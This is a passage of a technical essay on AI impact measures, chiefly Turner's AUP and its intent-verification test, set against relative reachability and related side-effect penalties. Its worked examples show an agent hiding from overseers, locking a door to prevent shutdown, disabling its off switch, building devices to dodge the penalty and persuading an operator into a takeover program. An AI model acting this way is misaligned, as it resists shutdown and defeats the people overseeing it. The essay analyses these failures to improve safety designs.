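Turner expected the test to stop concealment, among other tactics. The objection here is inferred from his definition, not taken from his critics. In the workshop example, preventing the person's reaction failed the test only because the reaction would not have affected the output of clips. When people are likely to stop the agent, hiding from them keeps it running and makes u_A more attainable, so the test may permit it.

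The coffee grid shows how badly this can go. As before, someone will switch off the agent if they see it going over the baby, but now the agent can first spend a step locking the door so nobody intervenes in time.

| First step | Best continuation | Steps until coffee | Attainable u_A | Granular form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (∅) | lock the door, go straight | 5 | 0.5 | allows |
| Step aside | finish the detour | 5 | 0.5 | forbids |
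| Lock the door | go straight | 4 | 0.6 | allows |

When the door had no lock, the detour passed because the agent risked being switched off. With a lock, the detour only ties with waiting, because an agent that waits can still hide and go straight. The granular form therefore now forbids the detour, which is the careful route, and allows the agent to hide. The coarse form does the same, because locking the door is the best action for u_A.

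Only the impact penalty is then left to deter hiding, and how well it does so depends on the budget N. *Towards a New Impact Measure* gives an example in which an agent that is 95% likely to be shut off can disable its off switch. The penalty covers three equally weighted goals, all of which the agent could achieve if it kept running. With N at 1 and an ImpactUnit of 0.5, disabling the switch incurs a penalty of 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9, more than any possible gain in u_A.

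If the chance of shutdown is p instead, the scaled penalty is 2p/N. An agent that would score 1 if left running and 0 if stopped gains p in expected u_A by avoiding the shutdown. Leaving aside penalties on the rest of its plan, avoiding shutdown is worthwhile when 2p/N is less than p, that is, when N is above 2. The probability cancels out, so the agent is no safer when shutdown is very likely or very unlikely. Hiding changes the chance of shutdown as much as disabling the switch does, so the same calculation applies. Turner would raise N until the agent becomes useful, but in this example the agent gains by hiding as soon as N reaches 3.

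### How small an action has to be

Turner's defence against most of these cases is to divide the actions more finely until one of the steps is visibly useless. He listed as an open question whether small enough actions exist. Even if they do, the coffee grid shows that finer division can cause intent verification to flag a legitimate step as well as one meant to game the impact measure.

Suppose the agent treats the first three steps of the detour as a single action. It then needs two more steps to reach the coffee, which makes five in total and a score of 0.5. If it instead waits for three steps and then goes straight over the baby, it needs six steps and scores 0.4. The bundled detour therefore passes, although its first step fails on its own. But a bundle of three steps also let the offsetting through in the workshop, so a bundle large enough to allow the careful route is large enough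 to allow the offsetting too.

Perhaps the designer could separate the two by choosing the actions better, so that a detour is one action and preventing a reaction is another. But to draw those boundaries, the designer must already know which combinations are innocent, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, raised a related doubt about the penalty. He thought AUP was clearly unsafe if its actions were too large, so he believed any argument for its safety that didn't mention their size must contain a mistake. He had once felt certain of a safety argument for his own design, until he found a counterexample. After patching the design, he tried to state every assumption and found some he hadn't known he was making.

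Turner replied that he had not claimed AUP was safe for highly advanced AI. He expected measured impact to approach a limit as actions became more fine-grained, and thought real actions were probably fine-grained enough. He later reported a tentative reformulation of the long-term penalty that seemed to give the same result however one divided the actions. That would help with Cohen's objection to the penalty but would not settle which steps the test should compare with waiting.

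### What the penalty contributes

Cohen also suggested setting intent verification aside to see what AUP accomplished by itself. Intent verification seemed to him sufficient for safety, in which case showing that the two were safe together meant little.

Cohen's example was an agent that persuades a human operator to run a particular program. Turner expected the penalty to deter an agent from winning people's trust, since trust is useful for many goals. Cohen thought the agent could argue for this one program without making it easier to get any other program approved. The program would start a new agent, which would take over the world, give the old agent a very high reward, and keep the old agent's ability to pursue other goals near its previous level. If that ability rose too far, the new agent could obstruct those other goals just enough to bring it back down.

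Turner doubted that persuasion would work like this. He thought that a takeover would make the old agent's existence more secure and so increase its other abilities. If the agent were secure only while pursuing its penalised goal, he said, intent verification was meant to handle that case. He also thought that such a plan exploits the way AUP measures ability, from the position of one particular agent with fixed inputs and outputs, and does not undermine the underlying idea of impact.

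Intent verification can catch part of Cohen's plan. Writing the code that balances the other abilities does nothing for the reward, so that step should fail. The steps that persuade the operator pass, because they make the reward more attainable. But if the operator would refuse the plain takeover code and approve the balanced version, perhaps because it looks more restrained, then writing the balancing code is necessary for the reward and also passes.

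Cohen was probably wrong that intent verification would be enough, since breaking the vase and openly taking over the world can both pass the test. His complaint about the argument is harder to dismiss, because Turner repeatedly appealed to the test to answer weaknesses in the penalty.

The reader with the delaying device then proposed a second device, which watches the agent and, if the agent ever stops for the rest of the epoch, undoes everything the agent has done since building it. The long-term penalty compares futures in which the agent stops, so it finds almost no impact. In the actual future the agent never stops, so the device never undoes anything. Turner objected that undoing effects uses energy, which is itself an impact, but he again relied mainly on intent verification to forbid building the device. The reader answered that they were arguing about whether intent verification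 could be relied on.

One participant in the comments on *Towards a New Impact Measure* described this as a general pattern. A critic finds a case where one part of the proposal behaves strangely, Turner says that another part deals with it, and nobody has shown that the other part captures what was missing. The participant asked for an argument covering all possible cases, or a demonstration that the missing idea was unimportant. Without either, they said, the lack of a known counterexample was weak evidence for the proposal, since people had been looking for only a short time and a capable agent would look much harder.

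## Ways to relax the requirement

Turner invited suggestions for relaxing intent verification, but he wasn't certain it should be relaxed. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he also asked whether the test should be tighter, so that the agent stays even closer to what a plain u_A-maximiser would do.

The post's one idea for relaxing the test is to let the agent choose among actions that are nearly the best for its goal. No later author seems to have published another. The other changes here are derived from Turner's definition, and he might not endorse any of them.

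Most of them are easiest to state in terms of what an action gains over waiting:

$$g(a)=Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(h,a)-Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(h,\varnothing)$$

The granular form allows an action other than ∅ only if g(a) is above zero. In the workshop, g(a) is 0.05 for making a clip and 0 for both wiping up the oil and preventing the person's reaction. It is also 0 for cutting the wire for a two-step clip when the agent could buy a better machine instead, and −0.1 for stepping around the baby. A good relaxation would allow cutting the wire and stepping around the baby but still forbid preventing the person's reaction.

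### Nearly the best action

Turner's suggestion applies to the coarse form, under which the agent would be "riding the optimal plan until it becomes too impactful". He called the extra actions near-greedy, but didn't say how close to the best they had to be. If δ is the permitted gap, the rule allows an action when

$$Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(h,a)\ \ge\ \max_{a'}Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(h,a')-\delta$$

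The coarse form excludes the careful way of making a clip if it is even slightly slower than breaking the vase. A small δ fixes this fault. If the careful way lowers u_A by 0.01, a δ of 0.01 lets the agent use it, and the impact penalty then gives the agent a reason to. Preventing the person's reaction lowers u_A by a whole clip, or 0.05, so it stays forbidden.

The second machine requires a larger δ. Buying it is worth 0.90 and making a clip is worth 0.85, so the agent can't use its existing machine unless δ is at least 0.05. A δ of 0.05 is still safe with ten steps left, because preventing the reaction is worth only 0.80. But if no machine is for sale, the best action is worth 0.50 and preventing the reaction is worth 0.45, so the same δ allows the agent to prevent it. Before choosing δ, the designer would have to know what opportunities the agent will meet.

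The right δ also depends on the length of a step. If the machine makes a smaller clip, worth 0.005, at each of a hundred shorter steps, wasting one step loses 0.005, which a δ of 0.01 permits. The comparison restarts at each step, so the agent can keep wasting steps.

The reader who had proposed the delaying device doubted that the agent could use the optimal plan at all, because if the best plan for u_A begins with a grab for control, even its first step is unsafe. Turner had suggested that the agent could keep repeating the favourable first part of the plan, but the reader did not see how that would work. In the workshop, it works when no machine is for sale, because the best plan begins with making a clip and repeating that step gives ten clips. When a machine is for sale, the best plan begins with buying it, so there is no harmless first step to repeat. Turner thought the agent might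 be able to stop before completing any such step, but he called all of this speculation.

### Accepting ties

The smallest change to the granular form is to allow any action with g(a) ≥ 0. The agent then no longer has to wait until the last moment. With ten steps left and an order for three clips, making a clip ties with waiting, so the agent may now make it. The change also helps when a clip takes two steps to make. Cutting the wire ties with waiting, at 0.80, and bending it afterwards gains 0.05, so the agent can make all five clips instead of one.

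The same change permits every action that failed the test only because of a tie. The agent is allowed to wipe up the oil and also to prevent the person's reaction. It is also allowed to fit the mask that hides the second machine, because fitting the mask and waiting were each worth 0.75. Turner's answer to Armstrong no longer holds for that case.

The agent is permitted to do either of the two tied acts in the workshop, but it has a reason to do only one of them. Suppose, ignoring all other penalties, that the person's response would add 0.20 to the scaled penalties on the agent's clips, and that preventing that response has a scaled penalty of 0.02.

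- Ten clips score 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30.
- Preventing the reaction and making nine clips scores 0.45 − 0.02 = 0.43.
- Wiping up the oil and making nine clips scores 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25.

So the agent prevents the reaction and leaves the oil on the floor. Accepting ties lets the agent prepare its work and start on time, but it doesn't make the agent more helpful, because the agent still gains nothing from help that u_A leaves out.

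### Accepting small losses

Accepting ties does nothing for the sidestep around the baby, which is worse for u_A than waiting. To permit it, the designer has to tolerate some loss, say up to ε:

$$g(a)\ \ge\ -\varepsilon$$

Setting ε to 0.1 allows the agent to step aside, and the other four steps of the detour already pass. This is the only change to the step-by-step comparison that directly answers Armstrong's objection that careful plans contain steps that lower u_A.

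If waiting does not lower attainable u_A, one permitted step can lower it by ε, and n steps can lower it by nε. With ε at 0.01, a hundred steps could use up the entire range of u_A. Turner's example of an epoch lasts a hundred years, or about 3.2 billion one-second steps, so ε would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to keep the total loss under 1. Dividing the same behavior into smaller actions therefore makes a fixed ε more permissive. If the agent sidesteps in ten small movements, each lowers attainable u_A by only 0.01, so an ε of 0.01 permits the detour that had needed an ε of 0.1.

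The designer could instead set one allowance for the whole epoch and subtract each loss from it. This limits the total loss, but the agent will still use the allowance wherever a given loss of u_A reduces the penalty most. Walking around a baby and hiding a machine both reduce the penalty, so the agent could use the allowance for either.

Relaxing the strict test could let the agent build the delaying device. Turner noticed that the agent could design the device to cause its delay only 99% of the time. Each of the 100 steps towards control then makes u_A slightly more attainable than waiting would, so they all pass even the strict test. The immediate penalty falls from 100 steps' worth to about two: one for the 1% of cases in which the device does nothing, and one for building it. Turner still expected building the device to fail the strict test, because it delays the agent's best plan by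 a step, and he didn't think the device would let the agent avoid the long-term penalty. Under the relaxed test, building the device passes if that delay reduces the attainable u_A by less than ε, and then only the long-term penalty could stop the agent.

### Testing several steps together

A test could also compare a run of k steps with waiting for k steps. As k grows, more of the honest plans pass. A test that covers the whole epoch compares a complete plan with never acting. The order for three clips, the two-step clips and the detour around the baby all pass that test.

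But a run passes as soon as it contains anything useful. If ten steps remain and k of them produce m clips, attainable u_A is 0.05 × (m + 10 − k), compared with 0.05 × (10 − k) for waiting, so the run passes whenever m is at least 1. A ten-step run could therefore make one clip, spend the other nine steps preventing reactions, and still pass.

A test on runs of steps can also give different verdicts as a plan unfolds. Turner wanted an agent to be dynamically consistent, meaning that it expects to judge its plans later as it judges them now. *Towards a New Impact Measure* rejects a way of penalising the whole plan at once because it lacks this property, and a test on runs has a similar weakness. Suppose the agent plans to make a clip and then prevent the reaction. The two steps pass together, but once the clip exists, the remaining step fails by itself. If the agent reverses the order, it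 can prevent one reaction because the plan includes a later clip, then replace that plan with a new two-step plan that prevents another reaction first. It may never make the clip. To prevent this, the designer would have to fix the runs in advance and hold the agent to them.

A better version, the necessity test, checks each step as part of the whole plan. It replaces one step with waiting, leaves the rest of the plan unchanged, and allows the step only if this lowers u_A. Unlike the original test, which assumes that the agent would switch to the best plan available after waiting, the necessity test assumes that it would carry on as planned. Cutting the wire now passes because there would otherwise be nothing to bend. Making a clip early passes because the plan would otherwise yield two clips instead of three. Preventing the reaction fails because the plan yields nine clips either way.

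The sidestep still fails. Suppose the detour is one step aside, three forward and one back into line. If the agent waits instead of taking the first step, the three forward steps take it over the baby and to the coffee at the fourth step, which scores 0.6 instead of 0.5.

The necessity test also has a loophole that the original test closes. The agent could build a second machine that won't run without its mask, which makes every step necessary to the plan, including fitting the mask. The original test compares the plan with what an unrestrained agent would do. Suppose the agent has spent one step on a frame that suits either design and has nine steps left. Both machines can run for the last seven steps, for 0.70, whether the agent commits to the design that needs a mask or waits and then finishes a plain machine. Because the two options tie, the original test forbids the masked design.

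### Charging for unhelpful steps

Turner's charge of 1.01 is a ban, and a designer might prefer a price. The charge on an action that fails to beat waiting could be

$$\text{charge}(a)=c+\lambda\,\max\bigl(0,-g(a)\bigr)$$

where c is a flat fee and λ makes the charge rise with the loss. The agent could then step around the baby if the penalty for crushing it exceeded the fee, and it would still have a reason to avoid pointless steps. Without the flat fee, every tied step would be free.

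But the agent can also accept the fee to game the penalty. In the earlier calculation, preventing the reaction raised the agent's score from 0.30 to 0.43, so only a fee above 0.13 would deter it. Cutting the wire for a two-step clip scores the same as waiting and incurs the same fee. The finished clip is worth only 0.05, so any fee low enough for the agent to keep making two-step clips is far too low to stop it from preventing the reaction.

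The incentive to accept the fee also grows with the impact concealed. If the person's response added 0.40 to the penalties instead of 0.20, preventing it would improve the agent's score by 0.33. A moderate fee would thus deter minor gaming but permit serious gaming. The gain is limited, because an agent whose honest plan is penalized too heavily can always wait and score at least 0. In the workshop, a plan that prevents the reaction can score at most 0.45, so a fee above that always deters it. In general u_A can reach 1, so the fee must exceed 1 to always work, which makes it the same as Turner's ban.

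### Making delay cost something

Much of the trouble with waiting comes from a goal that doesn't mind when it is achieved. The designer can change this by multiplying the value of each clip by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step that passes before the clip is made. Take γ as 0.99 and return to the order for three clips with ten steps left. Starting now gives

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,(1+0.99+0.99^2)\approx 0.990$$

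and waiting one step first gives about 0.980. Making a clip therefore passes, while preventing the reaction ties with waiting and fails. The coarse form improves as well. It had allowed the agent to prevent the reaction because all the options were tied for best, and now making a clip is the only best action.

Discounting does not help with the two-step clip, because cutting the wire and waiting still delay the purchase of the new machine by the same amount. It makes no difference to the sidestep either.

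The drawback of discounting is that it gives the agent a reason to hurry. Suppose the agent has twenty steps to fill an order for ten clips and can buy a second machine. Without discounting, it can fill the order whether or not it buys, so buying ties with waiting and fails the test. With γ at 0.99, filling the order on the old machine is worth 0.956, and buying the second one first is worth 0.970. The purchase is now the best action for u_A and passes both forms of the test, although the owner was in no hurry and the old machine was enough. For the same reason, it becomes useful for the agent to hide from an interruption that would only have delayed the work.

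The designer must also choose γ to suit the length of a time step. If γ is 0.99 and each step lasts one second, a clip made an hour from now is worth almost nothing.

### Cleaning up and covering up

The table shows the result of each rule on the main test cases, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. The results for whole plans assume that the rest of the plan makes a clip or reaches the coffee.

| Rule | Make a clip with time to spare | Cut the wire | Step around the baby | Wipe up the oil | Prevent the reaction |
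|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original granular form | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Near-greedy actions | allows | forbids | forbids | allows | allows |
| Accept ties | allows | allows | forbids | allows | allows |
| Accept losses up to ε | allows | allows | allows | allows | allows |
| Test whole plans | allows | allows | allows | allows | allows |
| Necessity test | allows | allows | forbids | forbids | forbids |
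| Charge a fee | at a price | at a price | at a price | at a price | at a price |
| Discount later clips | allows | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |

The last two columns are identical, and adjusting the thresholds can't make them differ. Wiping up the oil and preventing the reaction both leave attainable u_A at 0.45. A test that uses only that number and the values for waiting and for the best action has the same inputs in both cases, so it must give the same result. Testing longer plans doesn't help, because the agent could swap one act for the other anywhere in a plan without changing the number of clips.

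A more detailed model of the workshop might break the tie, but not reliably in the right direction. If the oil would eventually slow the machine, wiping it up helps u_A and passes. If the person's response would slow the machine, preventing that passes too. Both results depend on the output of clips, which is unrelated to why people would welcome one act and object to the other.

So the designer needs other information, such as what people want. The owner could add 0.06 to u_A for a clean floor. Wiping up the oil would then be worth 0.51, compared with 0.46 for waiting, and would pass even the original test. But this works only for chores the owner thinks of in advance, and the impact penalty exists because nobody can list everything.

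The agent could also use the penalty itself, which it already calculates. A rule might forbid a step only if it doesn't help u_A and lowers the penalties on later steps. Wiping up the oil leaves those penalties unchanged, so it would be allowed, but preventing the reaction removes 0.20 of later penalty, so it would be forbidden. This rule separates the two cases and is closer to Turner's original worry about steps meant to escape the penalty.

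Unfortunately, the rule also forbids sensible precautions. Suppose the next job is likely to spill oil and the agent first puts down a mat. The mat does nothing for u_A and lowers the later penalty, so the rule forbids it. The rule also forbids the sidestep around the baby for the same reason. To allow the mat and still protect the person's freedom to respond, the designer has to specify which effects the agent may prevent. An agent should generally be free to prevent its own spills but not to prevent people from reacting to them, and neither u_A nor the size of the penalty provides that distinction.

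### Too strict or too lax

Turner prefers a test that is too strict to one that is too lax, with good reason. If the test is too strict, the owner gets one clip instead of five, can see that something is wrong, and can change the rule. The owner loses at most what the goal was worth. If the test is too lax, the owner gets the clips and a low impact reading, because the gaming produces that reading. The damage falls on things that u_A leaves out, so it isn't limited by what the goal was worth.

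However, strictness alone is easy to achieve. A commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure* observed that an impact penalty fixed at 1.01 for every action would meet nearly all of the requirements on Turner's list, but the agent would never do anything. The commenter thought it was hard for a measure to depend on no human values, prevent every catastrophe and still leave the agent useful. The common limit in the table supports this for intent verification, because separating the oil from the reaction requires information about what people value.

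People are also unlikely to keep strict controls on a useless agent. Turner admitted that his plan to raise the impact budget slowly tempts greedy overseers to raise it too far, a point he credited to Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher. He also noted that designers won't know which new plans a larger budget allows until they try it. Both warnings apply to a designer who loosens the test a little at a time. The second is more serious here because an agent that successfully gamed the test would appear to be working as intended.

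A strict test is not always safe, either. In the coffee example with a lockable door, the original test forbids the agent from detouring around the baby and allows it to lock people out. Making the test stricter by requiring a larger gain from every step would not help, because locking the door gains as much in this example as making progress does.

If a designer had to loosen the test, discounting and the necessity test would be the best places to start. Each lets the agent begin work on time without letting it prevent the person's reaction, and the necessity test also lets it prepare a clip in two steps. Neither lets it walk around the baby, which requires a tolerance for losses. A tolerance large enough for that detour also permits any gaming that loses the agent no more than the detour does.

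## Penalties on change to the environment

Intent verification lets the agent break the vase because u_A does not depend on vases. A penalty on change to the environment measures how the workshop has changed, whether or not the change increased u_A. Several such penalties are older than intent verification. If one of them handled the vase, the oil and the person's reaction correctly, a designer would not need a test of intent.

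Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat such a penalty as two separate choices: a baseline, and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation between them and β is the weight of the penalty. They prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require damage. For example, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the benefit of saving a step by walking through a vase doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

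Designers have mostly used three baselines:

- *Starting state:* the environment as it was when the agent began.
- *Inaction from the start:* the environment as it would be by now if the agent had never acted.
- *Stepwise inaction:* the environment as it would be if the agent had waited instead of taking its latest action.

### Distance between states

The simplest measure of deviation adds up physical differences, such as how far each particle has moved. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, explained why this works badly in *Worrying about the Vase* (June 2018), three months before he proposed AUP. Breaking a vase gets the same penalty as saving one from breaking, because both change the world by the same distance. Random effects far away would also outweigh anything that happens in the room with the vase.

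*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* tries to keep only the differences that matter. It compares two cases: X, in which the AI is switched on, and ¬X, in which it never is. To give the second case a real probability, the switch-on signal passes through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The designer then describes each possible world w by a list of values, V_w, for millions or billions of unrelated variables. The suggestions include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is

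$$R=\max_{w}\bigl|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid\neg X)\bigr|$$

The penalty compares probabilities because small acts can have large consequences that nobody could foresee. If the AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter who then decides a close election, Armstrong and Levinstein would still count its impact as low. The variables are meant for detecting an AI that is taking over the world, which it could hardly do without changing some of them. The penalty would not protect a vase unless one of the variables happened to depend on it.

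As written, the formula can also miss large changes. V_w is the whole list of values, and with many variables every particular list is very improbable. For example, ten independent variables with two equally likely values each give 1,024 possible lists, each with probability 1/1,024. If the AI takes complete control of one variable, half the lists become twice as likely and the rest become impossible, so R is only 1/1,024. With a billion variables, R would be practically zero. Comparing the variables one at a time would give a difference of 1/2 and is probably closer to the intended measure.

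They also suggest measuring how easily someone could detect the AI's influence. An observer reads a random sample of all the facts about the world fifty years later, and the measure is the fraction needed before one case looks ten times as likely as the other. An AI that has reshaped the world leaves traces everywhere, so a small fraction is enough. The penalty would have to rise as this fraction falls. This version needs no list of variables, but it registers a broken vase only if breaking it leaves enough traces.

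### A list of permitted changes

Turner's alternative in *Worrying about the Vase* was a whitelist of permitted changes to objects. The agent divides what it sees into objects and estimates the probability that each one is a vase, a table and so on. If an action turns what was probably a vase into what is probably a heap of shards, the agent receives a penalty in proportion to the probability that shifted from vase to shards, unless the list permits that change. Each entry permits a change in one direction only, so the list can allow an oily floor to become clean without allowing the reverse.

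Turner tested this in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, where the agents earned points for reaching a goal quickly and lost none for breaking things. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. With reasonable levels of simulated sensor noise, the agent with the whitelist completed every world without a side effect. So the mechanism works when the agent's categories match what can go wrong. Turner gave an example where they don't match. Passing a magnet over a hard drive destroys the data, but the agent would still classify the object as a hard drive.

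Turner argued that an incomplete list would cause missed opportunities but not unsafe behaviour. However, he admitted that the agent was clingy, because the penalty counted changes that people made. The easiest way for it to avoid penalties might be to lock everything away in "some kind of protected stasis". The agent would therefore have a reason to stop people from making any change missing from the list.

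### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure which states the agent can still reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\bigr]$$

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under a policy π, and γ_r is a discount of at most 1. Reachability is 0 if the agent can never get there. If it needs three steps and γ_r is 0.99, reachability is about 0.97. With γ_r at 1, only the possibility of getting there counts.

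An older approach penalises the agent for making the baseline state itself harder to reach. Any irreversible act then receives the maximum penalty of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Barnett (2019), in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, adds that in a complex environment every action is irreversible in some sense. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a similar approach for agents that use software tools, in which a guard called POLAR blocks tool calls that are hard to reverse. Such a guard can stop an agent from deleting files, but it would also interfere with tasks that are themselves irreversible, such as sending an email.

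Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states in the set S:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\bigl(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\bigr)$$

In a small example, three facts describe the workshop: the vase is whole or broken, the floor is oily or clean, and the shelves are up or down. That makes eight states. The agent starts with a whole vase, an oily floor and the shelves up. It can break the vase, wipe the floor or take down the shelves, but it can't undo any of these. The clips don't count, and γ_r is 1.

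If the agent waits, it can still reach all eight states. If it breaks the vase, the reachability of each of the four states in which the vase is whole falls from 1 to 0. The other four are unaffected, so the penalty is 4/8, or 1/2.

Wiping the floor likewise removes the four states in which it is oily, so the penalty is also 1/2. The formula gives an unbroken vase no more value than a puddle. If the agent had a can of oil and could make the puddle again, there would be no penalty for wiping it up.

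The measure distinguishes between small and large damage, though not always by much. If the agent breaks the vase and takes down the shelves, it can reach only two of the eight states, so the total penalty is 3/4. With many vases, breaking the first adds a penalty of 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. The tenth adds less than a thousandth, so an agent that has broken ten vases has little reason to be careful with the rest. Scoring each vase separately would avoid this, but the designer would have to list the things to score.

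A simulated world with a box tests whether the measure can tell a recoverable change from an unrecoverable one. To reach its goal, the agent has to push the box either into a corner or, by a slightly longer route, to the side. Both pushes are irreversible in that the agent can't restore the exact starting state. It can return a box pushed to the side, but only by ending up on the other side of it, whereas it can never get a box out of the corner. Scores run from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the designer's preferred behaviour. Agents with no penalty or with the older reachability penalty scored 0. Relative reachability scored close to 1 with all three baselines, as did a version of AUP's measure.

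These scores show how well each penalty can do with the right weight. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight, β, and kept whichever scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not see. A designer who knew those preferences well enough to tune β this way would need a penalty less.

Unlike AUP, relative reachability ignores gains, because of the max in the formula. It would not penalize the workshop's agent for buying the second machine, as long as the purchase left every other state within reach. In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would have stopped it before it reached its goal. With the inaction-from-start baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents also penalized for gains left it alone. But penalizing gains discourages useful changes more than penalizing losses does.

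### Preserving future tasks

In their next proposal, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues justified counting reachable states by noting that people may want the agent to do another job in the same place afterwards. An agent that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it. So the agent earns an extra reward for how well it could perform an unknown second task, starting from wherever the first one ends.

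Each possible second task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the target. A task contributes γⁿ if the agent would need n steps to reach its target, so nearby targets are worth more than distant ones and unreachable ones are worth nothing. This rewards the agent for leaving the vase whole, but also for stopping people from using things up. If a person is about to eat some food, the agent can keep future tasks that involve the food possible by taking it away.

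Krakovna and colleagues use this kind of case to define interference exactly. Remove the reward for the current task, so that the agent has only the extra reward to pursue. If doing nothing is no longer the best policy, the extra reward creates an incentive to interfere. In a world with two states, food uneaten and food eaten, the agent has this incentive whenever

$$F(\text{uneaten})>(1-\gamma)\,F(\text{eaten})$$

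where F is the probability of each future task. With γ at 0.99, the agent interferes unless tasks that need the food eaten are at least a hundred times as likely as tasks that need it uneaten.

The paper's remedy is to add an imaginary second agent that has done nothing since the start. Both agents attempt the future task, and the real one earns the reward only once both have finished. If they need n and n′ steps, the reward is γ raised to the larger of the two. When the food would have been eaten anyway, the idle agent can never finish a task that requires it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the food. In a world without chance events, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction-from-start baseline, and the paper proves that the incentive to interfere disappears.

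The paper compares these rewards in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who will eat it, and the agent can take it off the belt. In another, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. A third is the box world described earlier, and two more contain two or three boxes that the agent may push to where it can't recover them. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

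| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Neural network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

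The exact method ran out of memory in the world with three boxes, and only the neural-network approximation could handle it. An agent using the approximation still caused about one side effect per episode there, compared with three for an agent that had no extra reward. This is fairly good evidence for the method in small worlds. It is better than the 2018 results in one respect, because the researchers chose the largest weight that still let each agent do the task, without consulting a hidden score.

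The proof doesn't extend to worlds with chance events. Suppose a person walks into the room and breaks a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and keep the vase safe in the others. To do both, it has to be compared with what would have happened on that occasion if it had done nothing. In a simulation, the designer can replay the same random events with an idle agent, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to make this comparison outside a simulation.

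### Interference and offsetting

The 2018 experiments compared all three baselines. In the sushi world, the agent using relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0, because it took the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents using relative reachability with either inaction baseline scored close to 1, because the person eats the sushi in the baseline too.

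A second conveyor-belt world tests for offsetting. The belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. With the inaction-from-start baseline and γ_r at 0.99, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline. It scored 0, whereas an agent without a penalty scored 0.98. In both worlds, a penalty with a badly chosen baseline was worse than no penalty.

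| Baseline | Takes the sushi from the person | Puts the vase back on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | yes | no |
| Inaction from the start | no | yes, if reversible changes cost anything |
| Stepwise inaction | no | no |

Stepwise inaction avoids offsetting because the agent is penalized for each action only once, when it takes it. After the rescue, the baseline already includes the rescued vase, so there is no further penalty to cancel. Delayed effects require an addition to the baseline. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, then by the time it lands, the vase would break even if the agent waited. The penalty therefore compares the predicted future if the agent drops the vase and then waits with the predicted future if it only waits, as AUP does.

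With this addition, stepwise inaction looked like the best choice, and some later work has adopted it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it so that waiting carries no penalty and the agent isn't penalised repeatedly for one action. The paper's penalty applies only to changes for the worse, which requires a judgement about what counts as worse.

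### Offsetting that people want

Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), later argued in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that stepwise inaction also prevents some offsetting that people want. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards does not reduce the penalty, because the baseline is now what happens if the agent does nothing with the door already open, and in that case the vase breaks.

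In her other, more alarming example, an agent accelerates to drive down a straight road and will keep its speed unless it brakes. There is a red light ahead, and a pedestrian is crossing the road. The agent already incurred the penalty for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerated, and from then on the baseline includes the collision. The penalty gives it no reason to brake and may even count braking as an impact.

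The inaction-from-start baseline gets both cases right, because the vase and the pedestrian are unharmed if the agent never sets out. But it also again gives the agent a reason to return the vase to the belt. Rescuing the vase was the task, while leaving the door open was incidental to it. Vika would use the task reward to make this distinction, by rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is safe and not only for the moment of rescue. An agent that put the vase back would then lose its reward. In the workshop, u_A would have to count the clips that exist at the end. If it counted all the clips the agent had ever made, the agent could make ten and then melt them down.

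The choice of baseline affects whether an agent has a reason to clean up after itself. Suppose the agent spilled the oil itself. With the inaction-from-start baseline, the floor would have been clean, so wiping it brings the workshop closer to the baseline. With stepwise inaction, the agent has already been penalized for the spill and the oil is part of the baseline, so wiping it up gains nothing. The measure also matters. Under relative reachability with γ_r at 1, an agent that can wipe up the oil can still reach a clean floor, so the spill adds no penalty and the agent has no reason to clean it up. With γ_r at 0.99, the extra step needed to reach a clean floor adds a penalty, which in the eight-state workshop is about 0.005 per step until the agent wipes up the oil. This is a weak reason to clean up when the agent could use the same step to make a clip worth 0.05.

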